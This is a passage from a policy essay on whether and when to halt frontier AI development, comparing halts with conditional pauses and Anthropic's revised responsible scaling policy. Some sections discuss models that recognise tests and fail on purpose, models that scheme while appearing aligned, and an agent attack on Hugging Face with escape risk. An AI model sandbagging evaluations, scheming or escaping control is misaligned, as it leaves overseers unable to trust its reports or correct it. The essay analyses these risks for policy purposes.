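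The rule compares waiting with going ahead at full speed, but most people who oppose a halt today don't want full speed. Suppose a two-year slowdown cut the risk from 20% to 10%. It would score 0.887, slightly better than the ten-year halt that cut it to 5%. If the slowdown cut the risk only to 12%, it would score 0.868, which is worse than the halt. Nobody can predict the effect of either policy to within two percentage points, so on numbers like these the rule can't settle the choice between Amodei's position and MIRI's.

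Amodei might object to this comparison because he denies that the chance of disaster is fixed. That is a reason to choose p₀ carefully, so that it describes how companies will actually behave rather than how the best of them could. The comparison is still useful, because a developer that has taken every possible precaution must still decide whether the remaining risk is small enough.

### Who may impose the risk

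The rule adds up good and bad outcomes regardless of who chose to take the risk. Bostrom's patient with heart disease decides whether to have the operation and bears the risk of it. With a superintelligence, a few companies would take the risk on behalf of 8.3 billion people, most of whom have no say in what those companies do. Everyone would lose if it went badly, but investors and customers would be the first to gain from a success.

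People do impose some risks on strangers without asking. For example, aeroplanes occasionally crash into houses. This risk is acceptable because it is tiny, most people benefit from air travel, and a public authority sets the limits. AI companies can also claim widespread benefits, but their own estimates of the risk are not always tiny, and they still largely set their own limits.

In the second example above, the rule favours going ahead despite a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, the expected number of deaths would be 415 million. No regulator would license a power station with that risk. Someone could reasonably hold that nobody may impose a risk above some low limit, even when the rule favours going ahead.

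Waiting also imposes risks. In the same example, the ten-year wait has a 7.7% chance of ending in some catastrophe, and people who are seriously ill now would lose their chance of a cure. A ceiling on imposed risk favours waiting here only if causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people believe that, and the law often reflects it, but it is a moral judgement that alignment researchers are not specially qualified to make.

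Since neither course can have everyone's consent, the fairest alternative is a decision by institutions that answer to the people affected. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and counts time for public debate among the benefits of pacing, but a say in how AI is used falls short of a say in whether companies build it. National governments represent only their own citizens, so an American decision to go ahead would expose people in Brazil and India to a danger their governments never accepted. That is a reason to decide internationally, even if the decision is against a halt.

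Whoever decides will need better evidence than the public has now. About a month after the attack on Hugging Face, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding urgent action to find out what had happened. METR saw much of Anthropic's evidence in the autumn but could not publish most of what it found most informative. Anthropic had an understandable reason, since details that speed up its rivals could make everyone less safe. But voters and foreign governments can't judge a risk from evidence that only a company and its invited evaluators have seen.

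## When a halt should begin and how long it should last

People who think the risk justifies a halt still have to say when it should begin and what should end it. Timing was one of the main disagreements in the pause debate of September 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Researchers may have little worth studying if a halt begins too early, but people may lose control of AI before a late one begins.

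### Reasons to stop early

Nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it could do irreversible harm. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and expects the answers to these questions to come too late. If he is right, a government that waits for proof of danger before starting a halt will act too late.

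Yudkowsky and Soares advise against merely keeping the option of a halt open. They write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". Waiting for evidence helps only if the evidence arrives while people can still act on it. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did provide some evidence without a catastrophe, and it helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. But it did not show how much further AI can advance before it becomes too dangerous.

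Delay also makes a halt harder to enforce. If training methods improve at the rate Epoch AI gives as its best guess, a training run that needs 20,000 H100s today would need 2,000 next year and 200 the year after. Within two years, such a project could become too small for intelligence services to detect. The research ban in an early halt would slow the development of better methods, though it would not stop it.

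AI that does research would make enforcement even harder. Dickens (2026) points out in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that if one person in a garage could use such an AI to do what once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would struggle to notice. Companies selling human-level AI would also have much more to lose from a halt, so they would lobby harder against it.

The researcher Katja Grace points out in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) that governments cannot stop AI development at the moment they choose. One of her readers lists the steps that would have to come first: winning over policymakers and the public, working out the details, and probably holding several rounds of negotiations. The reader guesses that governments would then agree to start the pause two years later. Dickens notes that by the time governments are ready, stopping as soon as possible may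 mean stopping at human-level AI.

Grace adds that a first pause would make a second one easier because governments would already have the machinery for it. She also thinks the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and that a pause would show people that institutions can control it. Another reader doubts that a first pause would help, because many people may be less willing to accept restrictions after COVID-19, even though scientists learned a lot from the pandemic. A pause in AI training would disrupt daily life much less than a lockdown, but the financial losses could still make it unpopular.

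In June 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, which is some evidence that a government can act quickly. Some of Grace's readers concluded that a frightened government could rapidly order the big American laboratories to stop. But such an order would not bind China, and restricting the release of one model does not prevent a company from training the next.

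### Reasons to stop late

Amodei compares research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology on bacteria. The comparison supports starting a halt late, because researchers cannot learn how to prevent deception from a model that cannot plan it. By contrast, he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

The comparison is a good reason not to have stopped for research in 2023, but we can't use it to decide how much longer to wait. Someone could call every new generation of models bacteria compared with a superintelligence, until it was too late. A pause in 2023 would also have given governments time to register chips and learn to inspect data centres, whatever the models were like.

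Some people want to save a halt for later because they think the world can keep one up for only a short time. Grace describes this as a belief in a limited stock of "pausing credit". A reader replies that people usually mean a company's or country's lead over its rivals. A developer six months ahead can stop for about six months before its rivals catch up, so it should choose those months carefully. An international halt does not use up this lead, because the rivals stop too.

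An early pause could make a later one politically harder. Bostrom warns that people may conclude the first pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. One of Grace's readers gives about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

Support for a halt may also grow. Dickens wants to stop as soon as possible, but accepts that mass unemployment might turn the public against AI strongly enough to overcome the financial interest in continuing. Politicians are already making the connection. In December 2026 Sanders repeated his call for a pause while warning about the consequences for American workers, according to Millonte (2026), in *Why does Bernie Sanders call for a pause on AI development?*

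### Where the answer flips

Suppose governments can sustain only one 24-month halt, and can start it now or in a year. Suppose also that the risk of superintelligence ending in catastrophe is 40% without a halt, and that a halt starting now would halve it to 20%. If researchers could learn more from the models available in a year, so that each month of research achieved twice as much, a halt starting then would halve the risk twice, to 10%.

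But there is a chance, a, that AI crosses the danger line before the later halt begins. The world then faces the original 40% risk. Waiting is better if

(1 − a) × 10% + a × 40% < 20%

This is true when a is below one third. If a is 20%, waiting leaves a total risk of 16%, which is better than stopping now. If a is 50%, waiting leaves a risk of 25%, which is worse. The answer also depends on how much more productive the later research is:

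| Research per month in the late halt | Risk after the late halt, if it starts in time | Waiting is better if a is below |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the early halt | 20% | – |
| 1.5 times as much | 14% | 23% |
| Twice as much | 10% | 33% |
| Four times as much | 2.5% | 47% |

If a is above 50%, stopping now is better even if the late halt would solve alignment completely. These limits are the same whether the original risk is 10% or 90%, because each halt reduces the risk by a fixed proportion. In this example, then, the choice between an early and a late halt depends on how soon AI might cross the line, not on how dangerous crossing it would be.

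If AI has a constant annual chance, a, of crossing the line and a 50% chance of crossing it within five years, a is 13%. Waiting is then better than stopping now if it makes research at least a quarter more productive. If AI has a 50% chance of crossing the line within one year, stopping now is always better.

The length of the halt matters as much as its productivity. If better algorithms let somebody evade the late halt after 12 months, its doubled productivity only makes up for the lost time, so waiting is never better. But if the public would support either six months now or 24 months later, waiting is better as long as a is below 79%. And if Grace is right that one pause makes the next easier, governments could halt development now and again later.

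### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's paper asks how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would give people longer lives on average whenever

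(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. On these assumptions, people should accept any risk below 97%.

MIRI wants to wait, not to give up superintelligence for ever, so the version of the model with a choice of dates is more relevant. People die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to wait is

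t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, people should launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
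| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, but this looks like a misprint, because Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

A long wait is unnecessary if research is fast, and often pointless if research is very slow. Waits are longest when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

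The model also implies that people should launch while the risk is still surprisingly high. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they should launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6%, whether it started at 20% or 95%. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2% of people would die of other causes during that year.

Bostrom calculates the best wait under several sets of assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if each future year counts as worth 3% less than the one before, and falls to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now.

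### Pausing after reaching AGI

Another version of the model supports a late pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is five years away, and until then research removes 5% of the remaining risk a year. Once researchers can study the actual system, that rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for the next year, then to 5%, and eventually to 2%.

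At these rates, the remaining risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years with the system, compared with about 6% over the same amount of time before AGI. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, they should get there immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before they would otherwise have reached AGI. If the initial risk is 80%, they should not hurry to AGI at all, and should pause for 2.2 years after reaching it.

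These results depend on rates that Bostrom assumed rather than measured. He has good reasons to expect research to go faster with the real system, but nobody knows whether it would go fourteen times as fast or only twice. The scenario also assumes that people can study the system safely before they launch it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a much more capable system might escape in the same way. Bostrom does consider a world where the ordinary death rate doubles once AGI exists, which shortens the 2.2-year pause to 1.3 years. But a danger from the system itself would be a reason to pause before building it.

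The results also depend on counting only people alive today. In a comment under the paper, Bostrom writes that he would not argue that this view is correct. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers the survival of humanity instead, so ordinary deaths no longer make waiting worse. Only the yearly chance, h, that something else destroys humanity does. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk from AI has fallen to h / (h + r).

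If h is 0.5% and research removes 10% of the risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to 4.5%. That takes 23 years instead of 9.4 if the risk starts at 50%, and 14 years instead of eight months if it starts at 20%. Even so, Binder was surprised that a risk of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

### A year, many years or decades

The proposed lengths differ enormously:

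| Proposal | Length | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | At least six months | Write shared safety protocols |
| Bostrom | Months to a few years, after reaching AGI | Study the system before launching it |
| Amodei | An extra year or two, by slowing down | Improve alignment before AI reaches critical levels |
| Lifland | Many years | Learn with high confidence how to build safe AI |
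| Yudkowsky | Perhaps thirty years or more | Develop a science that does not yet exist |

Much of this disagreement is about how fast alignment research could go. Suppose the risk is 50% and people want to reduce it to 1%. That would take 1.7 years if researchers removed 90% of the remaining risk each year, 5.6 years if they removed 50%, and 37 years if they removed 10%. At 1% a year, it would take almost four centuries, so a halt would make sense only if something else changed, such as enhanced researchers taking over the work.

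Lifland and his colleagues could be wrong that a year or two is too short, because nobody has measured how fast the risk falls. AI companies track publications and test scores, but neither measures how much less likely a catastrophe has become.

People also disagree about how much safety justifies a given delay. *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a five-year pause would clearly be good if it reduced the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, despite the preventable deaths in the meantime. That reduction would save an expected 83 million people alive today, but about 310 million people die of other causes in five years. Someone who counts only people alive today and expects superintelligence to prevent all those deaths should therefore reject the pause, while someone who gives enough weight to future generations should accept it, provided that waiting doesn't add as much risk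 as it removes.

Better medicine could make a long halt much easier to accept. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. Waiting fifty years would then involve less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though it would change his results considerably. Researchers could keep working towards a breakthrough during a halt that allowed medical AI.

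Governments may not be able to keep up a halt for as long as the research takes. As training methods improved, governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling on computing power and monitor ever smaller computers. Supporters of a thirty-year halt therefore need to show that governments could still enforce it in its third decade, when enforcement would be hardest.

### What could end a halt

A halt without an end date still needs a way to end. The treaty drafted by Yudkowsky and Soares has "unlimited duration". Its preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", but no article specifies which conditions would have to change for the halt to end.

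Some of Grace's readers see the lack of rules for ending a pause as a serious gap in proposals for one. One reports that the leader of an AI safety course opposed a pause partly because nobody had worked out when to lift it. Another thinks governments would never agree to a pause without rules for ending or extending it.

Lifland and MIRI would both wait until people understand how to build safe AI, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* also requires public support. Somebody would have to judge whether a method will work on a system that nobody can safely test. If researchers disagreed about this as much as they do now, the condition could remain unmet for decades, or a government could declare it met because it wanted to resume development.

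To allow for changes, the treaty would have the parties hold a review conference every three years and let inspectors test new models to see whether the limits were still right. Governments could use these powers to end the halt gradually, by raising the ceiling a little, testing the models that developers then trained, and lowering the ceiling again if something looked wrong. Each step would produce evidence that a permanent halt could not, but it would also carry some risk, because nobody knows which step would let developers train a dangerous model.

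The two drafts from MIRI and its leaders differ on who makes the decision. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, the staff of a new international agency would propose changes to the ceiling, and an Executive Council of fifteen countries would approve them. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present could approve a change. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could raise the ceiling. Lifting the ban on superintelligence would require an amendment that any party could block.

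Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could prolong the halt on its own by using its veto, perhaps because it feared falling behind once development resumed. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a few governments under pressure from industry could instead loosen the limits too soon.

Governments could instead agree to stop for a fixed term and then vote on whether to continue. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A fixed term would reassure people who fear a permanent ban, but companies would know when to have their chips ready, and opponents would know when to press for the halt to end. It would also matter whether the halt continued or ended if the members could not agree.

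Treaties without an end date often end anyway. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most of their intermediate-range missiles indefinitely. The United States left the agreement in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer follow it. An AI treaty could collapse the same way, long before anyone solves alignment. Its drafters should plan for that as well as for an orderly end.

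### Whether development would ever restart

Some critics fear that a halt would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that even a pause meant to be brief would have a considerable chance of becoming an indefinite ban. Its examples are the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing, which governments may never lift.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects investors to end AI development even if governments do not. AI is advancing quickly because people are putting enormous amounts of money into it. If a pause frightened them away, progress would depend on the much slower improvement of computer chips, and restarting would be difficult. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

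Bostrom describes two ways in which people might postpone a launch forever without deciding to. They might behave like a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always thinks "not today". Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few more decades. By then, others in the same position would have replaced them. Competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body with broad powers could keep putting off the decision.

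Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as wonderful as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She also questions why the present generation should make huge sacrifices to keep later generations from making the decision.

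Grace's argument about demand is convincing. Few people want to clone a human being, but almost everybody would want cures and greater wealth, so governments would face constant pressure to lift a ban on AI. A reader of her earlier essay raises a harder case for her argument, nuclear power, which some countries restricted or abandoned even though it is useful. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but China kept building them, so the technology survived and other countries can still return to it. A worldwide halt on AI would leave no country to keep the technology going, which makes Grace's argument weaker for the kind of halt MIRI wants than for a national one.

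The chance that development never restarts would have to be fairly high to outweigh a large gain in safety. A ten-year halt that cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5% scored 0.885 under the rule for comparing waiting with going ahead, while going ahead scored 0.80. If a world that never builds superintelligence is worth half as much as one with a safe superintelligence, the halt remains better until the chance of never restarting passes 22%. If such a world is worth nothing, as wolajacy comes close to saying, that threshold falls to about 10%.

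The fear of a permanent stop also conflicts with the fear of a sudden jump after a halt. If investors leave and companies stop buying AI chips, there will be little unused computing power to fuel a jump. If companies keep their data centres running and stay eager to train new models, they will probably press governments to end the halt.

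## Whether conditional pauses and company safety policies can replace a halt

Under a conditional pause, a rule would require developers to stop when tests found an ability they could not yet handle safely, and would let them resume once they could. If that worked, nobody would have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is or how long the missing research will take. Anthropic adopted such a rule in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones within months, so there are now about three years of experience to judge them by.

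### How a responsible scaling policy works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when deploying models or making them more capable would be too dangerous until those protections improve.

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company tests whether its models are close to that threshold. If one is, Anthropic needs certain safeguards, including classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and better protection against theft of the weights. Under the original policy, Anthropic had to stop if it lacked those safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches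 its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old text, in which Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It applied level 3 to some models in May 2025 but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more.

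A model can also gain a dangerous ability between two tests, so Anthropic's early policy included a margin. Anthropic tested after each fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods, and kept a sixfold buffer between its models and the threshold for dangerous abilities. A model that had just passed could grow fourfold before the next test and still be short of that threshold. The faster AI progresses, the sooner a buffer runs out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If AI research sped up until yearly growth was 81-fold, the buffer would last about five months.

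### The case for conditional pauses in 2023

Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to get that condition into the companies' policies. People who wanted a permanent stop could push for conditions that were almost impossible to meet. He thought companies would accept strict rules for future models more readily than an immediate pause, because they would be giving up possible profits instead of existing ones.

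In his plan, companies would first promise to stop at certain capabilities, and governments would then turn those promises into law. Developers could at first rely on tests showing that their models were too weak to seize control. For stronger models, companies would state openly in their policies that nobody yet knew what evidence of safety would be enough. A company whose models reached that level would have to understand them well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions, or stop making more capable ones until it could.

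Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy and was married to Anthropic's president, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development at once. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon. But he feared that a campaign for a full pause might lead to a partial one, with bans only in some countries or only on large training runs. Conditional pauses seemed to him a good compromise because people who think the danger is remote can still agree to stop if it appears.

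The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, thought that without better protections developers would have to pause at some point. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, since clear signs of danger would probably appear before a catastrophe. He accepted that a company imposing the remaining risk, perhaps a 1% chance of extinction, would hardly deserve to be called responsible.

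One reader of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called its estimate of a tenfold reduction in risk "wild", because much depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose the risk is 20%, and half of it comes from the possibility that alignment needs decades of research. A policy that prevented every other catastrophe but never paused development for decades would cut the risk only to 10%. To reach 2%, it would have to pause development for decades if alignment proved that hard, which is what MIRI asks for.

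All three men thought companies' promises would not be enough without regulation, but they argued that the promises would reduce the risk in the meantime and make good laws more likely.

### What a passed test is worth

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that fails the test may still have it, since the testers may have used poor prompts or given it too few tools. Hubinger suggested training the model on the dangerous task before testing it, which shows what it could do if it tried. This makes the tests much better but not perfect.

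Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and a test would find that ability 80% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. Now suppose a model with the ability recognises the test half the time and fails on purpose. The test then finds the ability only 40% of the time, and a clean result leaves about a 20% chance that the model has it.

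Training on the task makes deliberate failure harder, but it can't show what a model will do when nobody is watching. Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how to test this reliably. Anthropic's current policy still doesn't guarantee that such tests will be reliable, because models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The company's August 2026 risk report also says its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

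Even determining whether a model has a dangerous ability has proved hard. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, said that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such trials end.

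Anthropic added the safeguards despite the unclear result, as a cautious company should. But they had a reasonable cost and let it keep selling its models. Given the same uncertainty, a company would find it much harder to choose caution if that meant stopping development.

### Vague thresholds for loss of control

A threshold for helping to make weapons at least refers to a task that testers can describe, but nobody has described as clearly the point at which people might lose control of AI. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by its own models refers to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. Reasonable people could disagree about whether today's models meet this threshold.

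Anthropic has also changed its mind about which abilities require stricter safeguards. Its first policy included a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that calls for more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that reaching the original threshold required level 3 safeguards.

Its threshold for automated AI research is more precise. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts it as crossed if AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

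The July revision covers the case where AI help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools but stays level with them, AI is doubling the rate, but the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that a level trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it requires the company to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

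Hubinger expected vague thresholds to matter less than critics feared. He thought dangerous abilities would mostly arrive together, so a developer could measure whichever was easiest and stop in time. Christiano likewise thought Anthropic's level 3 threshold had well over a 90% chance of triggering before an irreversible catastrophe. An early trigger solves much of the problem if the developer then keeps its promise.

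### A condition that nobody can meet

Someone who thinks present alignment methods are inadequate can read Hubinger's plan as a halt with a delayed start, because nobody can yet meet its final condition for continuing. Hubinger knew the plan might work this way, and thought that being blocked would push companies to study their models instead of enlarging them. He hoped for a full understanding of what goes on inside a model, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from that goal in 2025.

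*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* is mainly about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals. It estimates that even on very optimistic assumptions, a developer would still need evidence favouring safety by 13 to 1 to bring the existential risk down to 0.25%.

Without those assumptions it would need far more. A developer that starts with a 20% chance of catastrophic scheming needs evidence that favors honesty by about 100 to 1 to lower that chance to 0.25%. Suppose an honest model always passes a certain test, and a scheming one passes it 90% of the time. Passing then favors honesty by only about 1.1 to 1, so it would take 44 independent tests of this kind to reach 100 to 1. The tests would not be independent, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next.

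Security has a similar problem. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic therefore expected that it might be unable to meet its own higher security standards alone. It could have kept those standards and stopped development when they applied, or written easier ones, which it rejected as contrary to the spirit of its policy. In February 2026 it instead stopped making the higher standards a condition for continuing development.

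### How Anthropic changed its promise

The changes began well before then:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The promise stays; a general case that a model is far enough from danger replaces fixed tests and the sixfold buffer |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to write the tests for each level before it develops models at the level below |
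| 2.2, May 2025 | The level 3 security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise to pause and separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may still consider pausing |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for automated AI research |

Some of these changes have good reasons. For instance, fixed tests go out of date quickly, and Anthropic thought criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it with an insider's help. But Christiano had specifically praised the requirement to define level 4 and its tests before going beyond level 3, and the second revision listed after 1.0 removed a rule much like it.

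The most important change came in 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to stop if future safeguards were not ready, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that the company did not weaken any safeguard it already had. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

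Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document and that it announced the change before reaching the higher levels. Both points are fair, but they also show how little a rival or a government could rely on the original promise, which Anthropic withdrew when keeping it began to look burdensome.

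Two narrower promises to delay remain, and both apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other situations it "would strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to.

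The missing case, in which several companies are close together and some are careless, is the one that worries supporters of a halt. The two remaining promises also depend on evidence about competitors' secret work. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that companies tend to act on such ambiguous evidence.

### Companies as their own judges

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, decide whether each risk assessment is good enough and whether development continues. They also propose changes to the company's safety policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees see the full risk reports. The policy requires outside review when a model has crossed the research threshold and the company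 has cut important evidence from the public report. The reviewers may criticise the company in public but cannot stop it.

The policy also lets Anthropic justify a model partly by pointing to the risk that other companies would impose anyway. If Anthropic does this, it must say so, and the board and the trust must both approve. This argument can be reasonable for one company but disastrous if a whole industry relies on it. If five companies each contribute four percentage points to a total risk of 20%, each can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the others.

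Defenders of these policies reply that outsiders can hold a company to a published rule. That is true, and METR could criticise Anthropic's risk report so sharply because Anthropic had put its reasoning in writing. Publicity also works without a binding promise. In November 2026 Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. By the end of the month, as Eadicicco reported, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, although neither of its two remaining promises clearly required this. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and its rivals need not join it.

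### Whether the policies reassure people too much

Simeon Campos, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), objected that the policies omit basic parts of risk management and understate the danger. In other hazardous industries, regulators commonly start by deciding how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but sets no numerical limit on its probability. A reader of Christiano's essay made a similar complaint, and added that companies would lobby to have their own weak framework adopted as law.

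Some defenders of the policies shared part of this worry. Karnofsky feared that governments might see them as sufficient and do nothing more, and Christiano thought the word "responsible" might give a false sense of security. Karnofsky still expected the policies to help. They would serve as a minimum if voters wanted strict laws, and would be better than nothing if voters did not.

So far, the policies have led to weaker laws than Hubinger hoped for, since his second stage was a law that would make developers stop. Anthropic counts it as a success that California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, but it admits that safety has made little progress with the US federal government. Nobody can tell whether legislators would have done more if the companies had promised nothing.

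In early 2025, a reader looking back on Hubinger's essay concluded that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", but that the same rules might be if international regulation imposed them. Hubinger replied that regulation was the second step of his plan. On that reading the two largely agree, and the record of voluntary promises is weak evidence against legally binding rules.

### Blocking models that lack a safety case

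A government could choose the thresholds, appoint the judges and apply the rule to every company under its laws, so a careful company would no longer fall behind a careless one in the same country. Amodei's November proposals include a version of this. Hubinger has also returned to the idea. elifland and romeo report that in November 2026 he favoured blocking companies from using new models internally, mostly as part of a system of risk assessments.

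*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026, AI Futures Project) describes the general scheme. Before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

Westover's first objection would hold even if the auditors always knew whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. A company could obey them and still develop methods that a hostile state steals and uses to build a dangerous model. It could also get so close to building a dangerous model that it had no time to improve its security or wait for an international agreement. Other governments would also find a company's promise to stop later much less credible than a halt already in place.

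Real auditors are far from infallible. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on personal judgement while companies, investors and perhaps politicians pressed them to approve. He expects them to give in, and companies would then continue just as dangerously with the auditors' approval. Vague standards would also let officials favour one company over another.

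Westover also worries that the scheme might stop development for too long and let an adversary get ahead. Either this or the opposite fear, that it would stop nothing, could come true, because a law that requires a "convincing" safety case leaves the main decision to the auditors. The rule would amount to a national halt if they insisted on evidence that nobody can produce, but it might block very little if they accepted the best argument available.

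A regulator of AI companies might also learn less than it hoped. Westover points out that if a model's bad behaviour can lead to a halt, a company has less reason to test the model on tasks such as hacking or to let outsiders use it. The public could then know less about what AI can do. Evaluators embedded in the company would reduce this problem, since they could see which tests it had avoided.

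Westover would start with rules that do not require anyone to judge a model's intentions. Governments could forbid companies to do AI research with models less than six months old, or with any model made after January 2026. They could also limit the compute used for that research, perhaps to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment, and governments would seek an international ban.

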